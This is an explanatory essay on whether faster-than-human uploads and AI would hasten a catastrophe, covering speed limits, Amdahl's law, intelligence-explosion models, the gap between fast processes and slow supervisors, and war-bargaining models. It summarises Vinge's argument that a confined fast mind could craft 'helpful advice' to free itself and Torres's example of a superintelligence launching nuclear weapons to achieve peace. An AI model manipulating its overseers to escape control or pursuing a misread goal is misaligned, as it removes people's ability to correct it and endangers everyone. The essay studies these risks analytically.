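# Could faster-than-human artificial minds hasten the destruction of a civilisation confined to Earth?

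## What exactly is being asked?

A faster-than-human mind is an uploaded or artificial mind that does the thinking of a human in a fraction of the time. Mathematicians, computer scientists and philosophers have argued since the mid-twentieth century about what such minds would do to the civilisation that built them. Some fear that they would continue human quarrelling and waste, sooner and on a larger scale, and that a civilisation with only one planet might not survive it. Others expect faster thinking to get humanity safely through its most dangerous period. The disagreement is partly about facts, but it also arises because writers have different kinds of mind in view and because "hasten" and "destruction" can each mean several things.

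### Uploads and artificial intelligences

An upload, or whole brain emulation, is software that reproduces the workings of a particular person's brain closely enough to think and act as that person would. Ordinary AI, such as a language model, is not a copy of anyone's brain. The difference matters because an upload would probably start with the original person's motives. *Whole brain emulation*, a profile by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, lists this as a possible advantage over other AI, but adds that humans can be "untrustworthy, selfish, and cruel" and that a strange digital environment might change the motives anyway. Operators could also copy an upload, or run it faster than any living brain.

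The speedup factor is the number of hours of human-equivalent thought that a mind completes in one hour of clock time. Subjective time is time measured by the amount of thinking done. At a speedup factor of a million, one minute of clock time equals nearly two years of subjective time. Torres (2022) calculates in *Would "artificial superintelligence" lead to the end of life on Earth?* that a student's 8.2-year doctorate would then take about 4.3 minutes. A million is only an illustration, and physical limits may keep the real figure far below it, especially for action in the world.

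Speed is only one way an artificial mind could surpass people. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom used that word for minds far more capable than the best humans at nearly all cognitive work. He described three forms, which the reading guide *Superintelligence 5* summarises. A speed superintelligence does what a human does, only faster, and the outside world would seem very slow to it. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects working together and does best on jobs that split into parts. A quality superintelligence, whether or not it is fast, can do intellectual work that people in practice cannot.

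A mind could be faster than a human's without being more intelligent. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, asked whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed through a thousand years of dog life, would reach a single human insight. He called thinking that is only faster "weak superhumanity". Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, also treats speed and intelligence as independent, and describes how gains in each might lead to further gains. In an intelligence explosion, each generation of machines designs a more intelligent one. In a speed explosion, computers double in speed with every two subjective years of design work. Once the designers are computers, the first doubling takes two calendar years, the next takes one, the next takes six months, and infinitely many doublings would fit within four years. Physical limits rule out endless doubling, as Chalmers says, but he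 thinks human brains are unlikely to be close to those limits.

In late 2026 AI systems already do many kinds of cognitive work far faster than people, and developers run them in large teams, so they partly fit both the speed form and the collective form. Nobody has yet created an upload by emulating a human brain, or even a mouse's.

Whether anyone has emulated an insect's brain depends on the standard. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes emulation from simulation. Both match the outputs of the original, but an emulation does so by reproducing their internal causes. The report gives the example of a language model trained on somebody's diary. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, the model will most likely make one up, whereas a true emulation of the person would retrieve the memory or report that there was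 none.

The newest work has centred on the fruit fly, which has roughly 140,000 neurons. In March 2026 Eon Systems, a San Francisco company, showed software modelled on 139,255 fly neurons and some fifty million synapses driving a simulated body, which walked, turned and groomed its antennae. The model lacks plasticity, the changing of connections with experience, so it cannot learn or form memories (Nexithon Technologies, *The Fly in the Machine*, 2026). The HHMI Janelia research centre then produced a new wiring map of a male fly's brain and nerve cord (the insect's counterpart of a spinal cord), which prompted many videos of virtual flies playing computer games. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, Mineault (2026) replied that "we have not uploaded flies". Most of the demonstrations whose code he could find did not run the full loop from sensation to movement, and the Beat Saber fly had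 overlearned one track of the game. The map gives the number of synapses between neurons but omits the exact strength of each synapse, the delay in crossing it and the electrical properties of each neuron, so modellers have to guess, borrow or fit those values.

Larger brains are much further off. Dueweke (2025), writing for the Allen Institute, a neuroscience centre, reports that the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku has run a simulation of a whole mouse cortex, with almost ten million neurons and 26 billion synapses. But the largest block of mouse cortex that anatomists had densely reconstructed by 2025 was one cubic millimetre, so modellers must infer most of the wiring in anything bigger. The largest human sample was about the same size, or 0.00007% of the brain. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that simulating the roughly 86 billion neurons of a human brain would require about ten billion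 billion operations a second and one to three petabytes of memory. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* estimates that a human emulation is probably a few decades away. There are at least some working systems to support claims about fast AI, but for now claims about what fast uploads would do rest on argument.

### The amplification argument

Suppose such minds arrive. The amplification argument is the claim that they would enlarge and accelerate existing human conflict and environmental damage. It does not depend on machines having any special malice:

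1. People already fight wars, build weapons of mass killing and damage the environment they live on.
2. The scale and pace of that damage depend partly on how much skilled thinking goes into it.
3. Faster-than-human minds would supply far more skilled thinking per calendar year, and some of it would serve the same ends, either because uploads share human motives or because people would direct the AI systems.
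4. Defences, treaties and restraint would not improve enough to compensate.
5. So faster-than-human minds would bring destruction sooner and on a larger scale.

The first two steps are fairly safe to assume. The fourth is the weak one, because the hours of thought that go into a new weapon could also go into a vaccine or a better way of verifying a treaty, and the first three steps don't show which use would prevail.

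The opposing claim is that capability need not lead to destructive use. Chalmers writes that an intelligence explosion might bring cures for all known diseases and an end to poverty, but also "an arms race of warring machines" and "the power to destroy the planet". Whoever holds that power might not use it, and he adds that predicting good or bad results requires some view of how intelligence relates to values. This shows that destruction is not inevitable, but the amplification argument requires only that somebody with enough power use it badly. A critic therefore needs evidence for a stronger claim, for instance that more capable minds would on the whole be less inclined to destroy, or better at stopping those who are.

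Who does the harm also matters. People, such as a general staff or a terrorist cell, may use fast minds as instruments, or the minds may do the damage themselves while pursuing aims nobody intended. Torres imagines a superintelligence whose only goal is world peace, and which launches every nuclear weapon on Earth because a planet without people has no wars. Better laws and diplomacy would help with the general staff but would do little about the misread goal. Uploads blur this distinction, because an upload that starts a war is both the fast mind and, at least in its motives, the person.

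### Wiener, Good and Vinge

People worried about the speed of artificial minds before any machine existed that could justify the worry. Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at MIT, founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), he used the example of checkers programs that could beat their own programmers after ten to twenty hours of training. He did not think these programs were cleverer than people, but their speed was enough to concern him. He argued that a person may not understand what a machine is doing until long after it has finished, when criticism is useless, just as a driver who reacts too slowly hits a wall before he can stop.

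Wiener argued that an off switch does not solve this, because the operator also has to know when to use it. He compared the operator to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles are sound but who falls over because no signal tells him where his limbs are. In another of his examples, the owner of a bottle factory set for maximum output may go bankrupt before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. His gravest case was "push-button war". Nobody could train a machine for it on real experience, because getting enough experience would probably wipe out humanity first. Its makers would have to use war games, and if the rules for winning the game differed from what the country wanted, the machine might win on points while the nation was destroyed. In this case people give the order, but the damage comes from the machine following it literally, so the case falls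 between the two kinds of harm.

Wiener attributed the trouble to man and machine working on "two distinct time scales", and held that it would arise whichever was faster. This is a strong point about slow people supervising fast machines, but it applies less to a world in which some fast machines check others, a case he did not discuss.

The statistician I. J. Good drew nearly the opposite lesson. In *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, Good (1959) had left open whether machines that design better machines would lead to utopia or to the extermination of the human race. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) began by stating that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early, meaning one that far surpasses any person in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, it would design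 better ones, and an intelligence explosion would follow. According to Barrat, in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, Good had in mind the arms race, pollution and war, problems so complex that only better thinking could solve them. His argument is an early form of the view that speed can rescue a civilisation from its own dangerous period. Good added the condition, which later writers often omit, that the machine must be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control.

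In a biographical note of 1998, Good wrote that he now suspected the word "survival" should be "extinction", because he thought international competition would make it impossible to stop the machines from taking over. His former assistant Leslie Pendleton gave Barrat a copy of the note. Good had not changed his account of the intelligence explosion, but he had lost confidence in how governments would behave while it happened.

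Vernor Vinge, a science-fiction writer, had made competition central five years before. He expected greater-than-human intelligence between 2005 and 2030, and argued that its economic and military advantages were so compelling that banning it would only ensure that someone else built it first. He also did not think that people could safely confine such a mind. If it thought a million times faster than its captors, it would have what it experienced as years to devise "helpful advice" that would also set it free. Vinge named human extinction as one possible result, but did not consider it the most frightening. He accepted that such intelligence might never arrive if hardware stopped improving or brains proved far more powerful than engineers supposed.

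### Sooner, likelier, or with less life first

Good's two verdicts concern whether humanity survives, but much of the argument about speed is about when it ends, and the two questions are easily confused. The claim that fast minds hasten a catastrophe could mean that they make it more likely to happen at all, that they move it to an earlier calendar date, or that less life is lived before it comes.

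These can lead to different answers. Suppose a world of ten billion people destroys itself after 1,000 years, having seen ten trillion years of human life. Now add ten billion uploads running at 100 times human speed, and suppose the same catastrophe strikes after only 100 years. The end comes 900 years earlier by the calendar, but by then the people have lived one trillion years and the uploads 100 trillion subjective years. The faster world has had about ten times as much life as the slower one if the uploads' years count, but only a tenth as much if they are excluded, as they might be by someone who doubts that software is conscious.

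"Destruction" here means an existential catastrophe, which is human extinction or a collapse from which civilisation never recovers. A collapse followed by recovery does not count, however many people it kills, and it could even slow the process down. Chalmers mentions that a nuclear war that sets technology back enormously might prevent an intelligence explosion. A war that wrecked power stations and chip factories would also stop the fast minds, and change would return to human speed. If people die out while their machines carry on, that is still human extinction, though some might regard the machines as civilisation's heirs.

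Two terms help to distinguish how likely a catastrophe is from when it happens. The hazard rate is the chance per unit of time that a catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. Cumulative risk is the hazard rate added up over time, and if it totals X, the chance of survival is e to the power minus X. Suppose a civilisation has a hazard rate of one in a thousand per year during a dangerous period that lasts a century. Its cumulative risk is 0.1, and its chance of survival is about 90%. If fast minds raise the hazard rate tenfold, to one in a hundred, and the dangerous period still lasts a century, the cumulative risk is 1 and the chance of survival drops to about 37%. If they also shorten the period to ten years, the cumulative risk is 0.1 again and the chance of survival returns to about 90%, but the one civilisation in ten that fails does so within a decade, when at human speed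 it might have had most of a century. Formal models of acceleration are attempts to work out how much the dangerous period really shortens as history speeds up.

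## How much faster could such minds act, and not only think?

A mind that thought a million times faster than a human would still have to wait for messages, measurements, machines and people, so it would not get a million times as much done. Those waits largely determine how much sooner it could cure a disease or build a weapon. *There is plenty of time at the bottom* (Sandberg, 2019) examines where such waits come from and which of them engineers could shorten.

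### Physical limits

Computing has the most room left to get faster. A molecular computer that switched more than about a million billion times a second would start to break its own chemical bonds, and Sandberg puts current computers about 100,000 times below that limit. Computers made from stranger forms of matter could in principle switch much faster.

The speed of a mind on such hardware is a separate matter, because some steps in a computation have to wait for the results of others. The longest chain of such steps is called the critical path, and extra processors do not shorten it. A computer with enough processors can add up a long list of numbers in a few rounds by adding pairs of numbers, then pairs of the results, and so on. But to calculate the paths of three bodies pulling on one another by gravity, it has to work out each moment from the one before. A large team of copies would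 therefore get through divisible work quickly, but speeding up sequential work would require faster individual minds.

Communication is already close to its maximum speed, since radio signals travel at nearly the speed of light and signals in optical fibre at about 70% of it. At fibre speed, a message to the far side of the Earth and its reply take about 0.19 seconds. A mind sped up 1,000 times would experience that as a wait of three minutes, and one sped up a million times as more than two days. Sandberg compares this to an empire, which cannot hold together if a rebellious province has time to dig in before the capital's army arrives. He expects faster local processing to shift decisions away from the centre, which suggests that fast minds on different continents might find it harder to act together than people do now.

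Sensors also limit how fast such minds could act, because the more readings a sensor takes per second, the less light or sound it collects in each one. If a camera gathers 10,000 photons per exposure, the random variation is roughly the square root of that number, or 100, so the error is about 1%. An exposure a thousand times shorter gathers only ten photons, and the error rises to about 30%. Sandberg suggests that the real limit on the speed of a decision may be how much uncertainty the decider will accept.

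### From command to response

Machinery is slower still. Sandberg estimates how long a controller waits for a machine to respond to a command. If the machine is L metres across and signals travel at v metres a second, the round trip takes 2L/v seconds, during which a processor running at f cycles a second completes 2Lf/v cycles. The article prints this as 2L/vf, which must be a slip, because dividing by f gives an answer in seconds squared. It would also mean that a faster processor waits fewer cycles, when Sandberg's point is that the world seems more sluggish to a faster controller.

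His fuller version adds the time the machine takes to move, which for many physical systems grows in proportion to size. With the same correction, the wait is (2/v + K)Lf cycles, where K is the machine's sluggishness in seconds per metre. If a robot arm one metre long needs half a second to move, and signals travel at 200,000 kilometres a second, the signals take ten billionths of a second and the movement takes fifty million times as long. A mind with a speedup factor of 1,000 would wait about eight subjective minutes for the arm, and one with a factor of a million nearly six subjective days.

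Smaller machines respond faster. At the same value of K, a part one millimetre long responds in half a millisecond. Fast minds would gain the most from tiny devices nearby, and much less from cargo ships, wheat fields or setting concrete.

### Amdahl's law

The computer engineer Gene Amdahl gave his name to a rule for how much a whole job gains when only part of it speeds up. Let a project take one unit of time, of which a fraction p is thought and the remaining 1 − p is everything else. If thought runs s times faster, it takes p/s, while the rest still takes 1 − p. The project as a whole therefore runs faster by a factor of

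1 / ((1 − p) + p/s).

If thinking takes up 90% of a project's time and becomes 1,000 times faster, while the rest stays the same, the whole project runs 1 / (0.1 + 0.0009), or about 9.9, times faster. A project that used to take ten years would take a year and about three days, with the thinking taking up only the three days. Making thought a million times faster instead would save only about three more days. Thorstad (2022) points out in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that if a tenth of a process cannot be sped up, the whole can never run more than ten times faster.

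Finishing the project sooner means shortening the remaining year of physical work. Simulations might replace some of the experiments, or robots might do the work faster. The table covers the same project, with thought running 1,000 times faster in every row, and assumes that simulations run as fast as thought.

| Physical part of the project | Overall speedup |
|---|---|
| 10% of the original time, unchanged | 9.9 |
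| Simulation replaces half of it | 19.6 |
| Robots do all of it five times faster | 47.8 |
| Simulation replaces half, robots speed up the rest | 91.3 |
| 50% of the original time, unchanged | 2.0 |

Shortening the physical part of the work matters far more than any further gain in thinking speed. Simulations and robots can both help, but each has limits. A simulation can replace an experiment only where people already understand the process well enough to model it, and detailed simulations can be slow. A robot can work through the night, but that does not make a cell culture grow faster.

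Amdahl's law also assumes that the project stays the same. If thinking took almost no time, researchers would choose different projects and plan their experiments much more carefully. The most optimistic estimates depend on these changes.

### A century of progress in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, argue that AI able to replace human researchers would probably bring a hundred years of technological progress within ten. They start from a standard model in economics:

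growth rate of technology = α × S^0.75 × A^−2.4.

Here S is research effort, A is the level of technology already reached and α is a constant. The power of 0.75 accounts for researchers duplicating one another's work, and the negative power accounts for ideas getting harder to find as the easy ones run out. In this model, human research effort growing at 4% a year produces technological growth of 1.25% a year. For technology to grow ten times as fast, at 12.5% a year, effort must first jump about 21.5-fold, because 21.5 to the power 0.75 is 10. It must then grow by 40% a year to keep up with the increasing difficulty. After a decade, the initial jump and the yearly growth together bring effort to roughly 600 times its original level.

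MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to supply far more than that. In their conservative scenario, total research effort grows fivefold each year once AI matches human researchers, even though developers can no longer make training runs bigger and AI does not speed up its own improvement. Over ten years, effort grows about ten-millionfold, which in the model corresponds to more than three centuries of progress.

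MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that the need for experiments and equipment would slow progress, but argue that the delay would not be decisive. Overall progress is an average across fields, so mathematics and computer science could advance quickly even while particle physics is delayed by the need to build accelerators. Researchers could reuse old data. They could also spend the equivalent of millions of years of human thought on choosing the most informative experiments, and run many of them at once, first with human hands and later with robots. To allow for physical delays, MacAskill and Moorhouse raise the effort required to 10,000 times the original, which is still a thousandth of the effort available in their conservative scenario.

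That margin depends heavily on how well thought can substitute for experiment. In their formula for physical limits, extra thinking can make up for missing equipment without limit, though with diminishing returns, whereas Amdahl's law would cap the gain. In a footnote they try a harsher model, in which progress rises only with the logarithm of effort. In that model the ten-millionfold increase yields growth of just under 20% a year, compared with the 15% needed for the tenfold acceleration, before they allow for ideas getting harder to find. They concede that there "the case no longer seems clear". Nobody has measured how research responds to a ten-millionfold increase in effort, so their conclusion that a century of progress in a decade is more likely than not is a judgement that extrapolates far beyond the data.

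The physical economy might speed up too. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe an "industrial explosion", in which robots build the factories that make more robots. Factories now take one to three years to build, although Tesla built one in Shanghai in ten months. If a set of automated factories could double itself in two years, and three-quarters of them worked on expansion, the total would double about every two and a half years. They think much faster rates are possible later. Such growth would need vast amounts of energy, but even the slower rate would steadily reduce the physical share in Amdahl's sum.

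### How short can the loop get?

AI that improves AI could make thought faster over time. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, argues that the outcome depends on the generation time, which is the time from one AI system to its improved successor. In Chalmers's speed explosion, the first doubling of speed takes two years and each later one takes half as long as the last, so speed would become infinite at a definite date. Ord proves that such growth requires generation times to shrink towards zero fast enough for their sum to stay finite. A minimum generation time therefore rules out such growth, however large the improvement in each generation.

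It seems very likely that there is a minimum time for each round of AI self-improvement. Ord estimates that designing a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing machines takes decades and that improving the main training process takes months. An AI can redesign its own scaffold, the software that surrounds the model and gives it tools, in seconds. But the scaffold is only a small part of what makes an AI good at research, so the gains from redesigning it would soon run out.

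Growth could still be very fast even if there were a minimum doubling time. Suppose no doubling in Chalmers's example can take less than a month. The first five doublings would take just under four years. After that, the machines would double in speed every month, becoming about 4,000 times faster each year until they reached some other limit. Ord thinks a plausible course would begin with exponential growth at human speed, accelerate as AI takes over the research, settle into a faster exponential and finally level off.

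Thorstad doubts that AI could sustain accelerating growth for long enough to leave human intelligence far behind, partly because ideas get harder to find. American regulators approved more than forty new drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s. Chipmakers kept doubling the number of transistors on a chip only by adding labour and money, while the productivity of their research fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014. Thorstad also argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than computing power. For example, exponential increases in computing have brought only linear gains in chess ratings.

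The evidence that research productivity is falling is solid, but MacAskill and Moorhouse's model already includes this decline, so the dispute is over whether AI effort can grow fast enough to more than offset it. The chess example is weaker than it looks. Ord notes that the usual chess rating is the logarithm of a more basic measure of strength, based on the odds of winning. On that measure the same progress is exponential, and neither scale is obviously the right one for intelligence.

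More importantly, Thorstad disputes a rise in intelligence of several orders of magnitude, but a far smaller acceleration could be dangerous. Ord observes that even if AI made its own development only ten times faster, with no runaway growth, each year would bring a decade of progress. He also expects the processes that create risk to speed up more than those that reduce it, such as safety research and society's efforts to understand what is happening. If he is right, differences in speed alone give some support to the fourth step of the amplification argument, that defences and restraint would not keep up.

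### Institutions and finished results

Organisations may be slower than machinery. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but they think the pace of that transformation will depend more on human and organisational change than on what the systems can do. They give the example of medicine, where AI may well speed up drug discovery but clinical trials take years because of regulation and the risk to patients. They ask whether regulators could reform the process or accept more testing by computer simulation. They also see a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended work. When they had leading AI agents conduct open-ended AI research and write it up, expert reviewers rejected the papers.

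Software is a good test of their view because writing it involves almost no physical work. If faster thinking turned easily into finished products anywhere, it should do so there. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. According to *Beyond Code Generation* (2026), they estimate that AI tools, including agents that work on their own, raised the number of commits (saved sets of changes to code) by 180%, but the number of projects by 50% and the number of releases by only 30%. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) cites a further finding from the same research, that more new applications reached software marketplaces without a corresponding rise in total use.

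Amdahl's law, applied to these numbers, gives an estimate of how far coding speed alone could increase the rate of releases. If commits measured the speed of coding and releases measured the speed of the whole process, coding would account for about 36% of the work behind a release, and even infinitely fast coding would raise the rate of releases by only 56%. The estimate is crude because commits and releases vary in size.

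Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, used records of 300 million work events at 718 firms to compare firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. Coding productivity rose, but software output did not rise to match. With AI agents, the obstacle was code review, in which developers check one another's changes before accepting them. Reviews took longer and drew more comments, and a larger share of the changes needed revision.

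These results support Kapoor and colleagues for now, but they come from a stage when people still do much of the checking. If AI systems learn to review code reliably, checking will take less time and the delay will come from elsewhere, perhaps from customers having to find and trust the new product. Competition also puts pressure on institutions to move faster. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that if most countries kept slow permits for factories and one waived them, that country would soon have most of the world's industry. So the software evidence is a good reason to expect effects to lag well behind capabilities, but it is weak evidence of how long the lag will last.

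### The cybernetic gap

Slow institutions can delay only the actions that have to go through them. In financial markets, the delay in trading fell from seconds around 2000 to milliseconds by 2010, and no person approves each trade. Sandberg calls a difference in speed between a process and those who are supposed to control it a "cybernetic gap". If a supervisor takes ten minutes to notice a problem and respond, a mind running 1,000 times as fast as a human one has about a week of subjective time to carry on before the response.

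Control can fail suddenly as a process becomes faster relative to its controller. A helmsman who reacts too late, for example, corrects for a position the boat has already left, and the boat swings from side to side. Sandberg notes that if the controller and the process speed up together, nothing changes, so a supervisor as fast as the machines it watches could in principle keep control.

Someone still has to tell the fast supervisor what to look for. Stock exchanges use circuit-breakers, automatic rules that halt trading when prices or volumes move too sharply. They work within milliseconds, but they stop only the kinds of event their designers described in advance, and Sandberg warns that they can create a false sense of security. He also describes an "ethical gap" between the speed of computation and the speed of the human world, where people decide the machines' goals. MacAskill and Moorhouse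 illustrate the same difficulty by imagining people living through the past century's technological change while awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

Governments can narrow these gaps by slowing the machines down. Sandberg mentions compulsory delays on stock exchanges, and thinks that a strong enough government could set speed limits elsewhere. But whoever accepts a limit may lose to a rival who does not. In his example, a drone pilot becomes the slowest part of the system as the rest gets faster, and so lowers its performance, but the pilot also bears moral responsibility and needs time to think. National leaders could face the same pressure in a nuclear crisis, where a missile's flight time may already leave them only minutes to decide.

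## Would faster minds make wars likelier or harder to stop?

Governments could go to war over fast minds, or with their help, even if the machines had no hostile aims. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes several ways a race between the United States and China to build superintelligence could lead to war. Leaders would have less time to decide in a crisis and more reason to let machines decide for them. Each side would find it harder to tell which was stronger. It might also fear a first strike that destroyed its nuclear weapons, or expect its power to shrink so quickly that it would do better to fight at once. The paper treats losing control of AI as a separate danger, so these routes to war require only that governments behave much as they have before.

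### Ten minutes or seven days

Suppose a warning system indicates that missiles will land in ten minutes. For a mind running 1,000 times faster than a human, ten minutes is about seven subjective days. It could compare the warning with past false alarms, look for signs of a faulty sensor and think through each possible response. If it finished within one minute, or nearly 17 subjective hours, it could give the president a short, carefully argued brief. But the president would still think at human speed, and would have nine minutes left to approve or refuse a launch.

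Fast minds on opposing sides could also exchange messages over optical fibre, about 3,000 times in ten minutes even from opposite ends of the Earth. They might establish that the warning was false in less time than two leaders would need to begin a telephone call. Both governments would have to agree to this in advance and trust what the other's machine sent.

But extra time to think does not provide more evidence. The radar produces ten minutes of readings however quickly the analyst thinks, and if those readings are consistent with both an attack and a fault, a week of thought may not be enough to tell which it is.

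Faster thinking does not shorten a missile's flight, so it would speed up a war mainly where the weapons work at computer speed, as in cyberattacks, or where automated forces respond to each other without waiting for people. Rendall and colleagues expect a race to speed up that kind of automation. Two automated systems that each took two seconds to respond could exchange 150 rounds of attack and reply in ten minutes. This is the cybernetic gap in a military setting, and it would make a war both easier to start and harder to stop. By the time leaders had understood the first clash and ordered a halt, the fighting could have spread far beyond it.

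Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, warn that current AI systems could speed up escalation, amplify leaders' psychological blind spots and overwhelm leaders with information. A mind that wrote a week's worth of analysis in ten minutes could worsen that overload. It could summarise its own work, but leaders would then depend on its choice of what to leave out.

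### Letting machines decide

If humans are the slowest part of a system, a government may be tempted to remove them. Rendall and colleagues point to a precedent in the Soviet "dead hand", a system for launching nuclear weapons if an attack had killed the country's leaders. They think automation might appeal most to weaker states that are losing ground. Such states may fear that an enemy would destroy their command posts before anyone could give an order, and automatic retaliation would make such an attack less attractive. Survey experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz, cited in Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), suggest that automated systems may also make nuclear threats more credible because people have less control over them.

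Rendall and colleagues accept that a machine might decide more rationally than a frightened leader. But AI that is excellent at some tasks can miss things that people grasp intuitively, and adversaries can manipulate it with misleading inputs. Officials who don't recognise these weaknesses may rely on it too much, especially in a crisis.

According to Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have given some kind of assurance that people, not machines, will decide whether to use nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, China, the United Kingdom, France, India and Pakistan. The other two are North Korea and Israel. Rendall and colleagues doubt that every nuclear power would keep to this. A state that feared a sudden attack would have a strong motive to break its promise, and its rivals might struggle to tell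 whether a person or a program made the final decision.

The promises cover the decision to launch, but not the information behind it. In spring 2026, during the American war with Iran, the US military began planning an operation against a Chinese ship in the Middle East because of a false intelligence report that the ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme (Lillis and Cohen, 2026, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, CNN). Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, says an analyst at US Special Operations Command had generated the report with a large language model. Officials found the error shortly before they were due to board the ship, according to Geo News' *AI-generated false intelligence nearly triggered US operation against Chinese ship* (2026).

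Biddle writes that the incident could have led to human extinction. That overstates the risk, because boarding a ship is many steps away from a nuclear exchange, and people caught the mistake. But people were in charge throughout, so a rule that humans must approve every launch would not have prevented the error. If AI let intelligence staff produce reports many times faster while the checking stayed at human speed, more such errors would get through.

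### Who is stronger?

War destroys things that both sides value, so there is usually some bargain that both would prefer to fighting. The political scientist James Fearon asked in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) why rational governments sometimes fail to find it. One reason is that they disagree about who would win.

Suppose two states dispute a prize worth 1, and each would lose 0.1 by fighting a war, whoever wins. If both agree that state A has a 70% chance of winning, A expects 0.6 from a war and state B expects 0.2. That leaves 0.2 to bargain over, and any split that gives A between 0.6 and 0.8 is better than war for both. Now suppose A still puts its chance at 70%, but B puts its own at 60%. A will accept no less than 0.6 and B no less than 0.5. These demands add up to 1.1, which is more than the whole prize, so no bargain can satisfy both.

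AI could widen such disagreements. Inspectors can count aircraft and missiles, but Rendall and colleagues note that AI is hard to count and that tests of its abilities are imprecise and often wrong. One side might also enter a confrontation not knowing that the other has hacked its computers and that its weapons will not work. Estimates would also go out of date quickly. If technology advanced ten times faster than now, a three-month-old assessment of a rival would be as outdated as a two-and-a-half-year-old one is today.

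On the other hand, fast minds could be very good at intelligence work and help governments check whether others were keeping arms-control agreements. But better spying does not necessarily bring the two sides' beliefs closer together. If each side learns more about the other's weak points but not its own, both may become more confident.

### Fear of a disarming strike

Nuclear deterrence works only if enough weapons would survive an attack to make retaliation terrible. Some analysts worry that superintelligence could find a rival's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or design an impenetrable missile defence. Rendall and colleagues report that Fearon disagrees, arguing in his 2025 essay *One Does Not Simply Dismiss the Nuclear Revolution* that countermeasures could defeat such attempts and that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome them.

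Suppose a state has 100 hidden nuclear weapons, and an attacker has a 99% chance of finding and destroying each one. If the outcomes are independent, the chance of destroying them all is 0.99 to the power 100, or about 37%, so the attacker is more likely than not to suffer nuclear retaliation. To have a 90% chance of destroying them all, it would need about a 99.9% chance of destroying each one. The attacker's fast minds also depend on sensors and missiles that cannot speed up as much as thought can, and the defender can use fast minds of its own to design decoys and hiding places.

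But the outcomes might not be independent. A new way of detecting submarines could expose the whole fleet at once, and the defender might not know. Rendall and colleagues mention that spies might also limit the attacker by soon passing any such advantage to the other side, but a few months could be long enough to use it.

Even if Fearon is right that a surprise attack is unlikely to succeed, a leader who wrongly believes that the country's weapons are vulnerable may launch them early to avoid losing them. Fearon's argument can prevent a panicked launch only if leaders believe, during a crisis, that it applies to a technology they have never faced.

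### The commitment problem

States may fight even when they agree on who is stronger. This can happen when a rising power cannot credibly promise not to use its future strength against a rival, which is known as a commitment problem. Even if the rising power is sincere, nothing would force it to keep that promise once it is strong enough. The declining state may therefore prefer to fight while it still has a good chance of winning.

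Take A and B again. A's chance of winning a war is p1 now and will be p2 later, after B has grown stronger. War costs A an amount cA and B an amount cB. The weight that A gives to the future is d, and the weight it gives to the present is 1 − d. If A fights now, it can expect p1 − cA. If it keeps the peace, B might give it the whole prize for the time being, which is worth 1 − d. Later, A can hope for at most p2 + cB, because B would fight rather than concede more than that. So A fights now if

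p1 − cA > (1 − d) + d(p2 + cB).

Suppose d is 0.9 and each side loses 0.1 by fighting. A now has a 0.7 chance of winning, so fighting is worth 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6 to A. If its chance will fall to 0.2, waiting is worth 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.37, so A fights. If its chance will fall only to 0.6, waiting is worth 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.73, so A does not fight. With these numbers, A fights if its chance will fall below about 0.46.

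The formula assumes the case most favourable to peace, in which A later gets the best bargain B would accept. If A instead expects B to offer only just enough to avoid a war, waiting is worth p2 − cA. Even the fall to 0.6 then leads A to fight, because waiting is worth only 0.55.

The speed of the change matters as well as its size. If the future has a weight of 0.9, this year's use of the prize is a tenth of its total value. Suppose A's chance of winning falls from 0.7 to 0.2, and A gets the best available bargain each year. If the fall takes ten equal yearly steps, waiting is worth about 0.73 at the start and A keeps the peace. If it happens within a single year, waiting is worth 0.37 and A fights. Fast diplomats could hold thousands of rounds of talks in that year, but B could still hand over at most one year's use of the prize before the balance shifted.

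A war is also harder to end for the same reason. A ceasefire gives the faster-growing side time to pull further ahead, so the other side has a reason to keep fighting unless it can trust the terms to last.

An intelligence explosion is the extreme case of a rapid shift in power, but Rendall and colleagues see several reasons to doubt that states would go to war to stop one. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and cyberattacks on a rival's AI programme might fail. A government could bomb its rival's data centres, but the leading AI powers, the United States and China, both have nuclear weapons, and Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either starting a war over what looks like harmless research. The formula supports this last point. If war would cost A as much as the whole prize is worth, fighting now is worth 0.7 − 1 = −0.3, and no loss of power makes it worthwhile.

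But a government can risk nuclear war without deciding to start one. Rendall and colleagues note that the United States did this during the Cuban missile crisis, and think a state might do so again if it saw that a rival's AI was improving itself rapidly. They also point to Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips and whose status China and the United States already dispute. War may therefore be more likely to start from an existing dispute that becomes more dangerous because each side believes time is running out.

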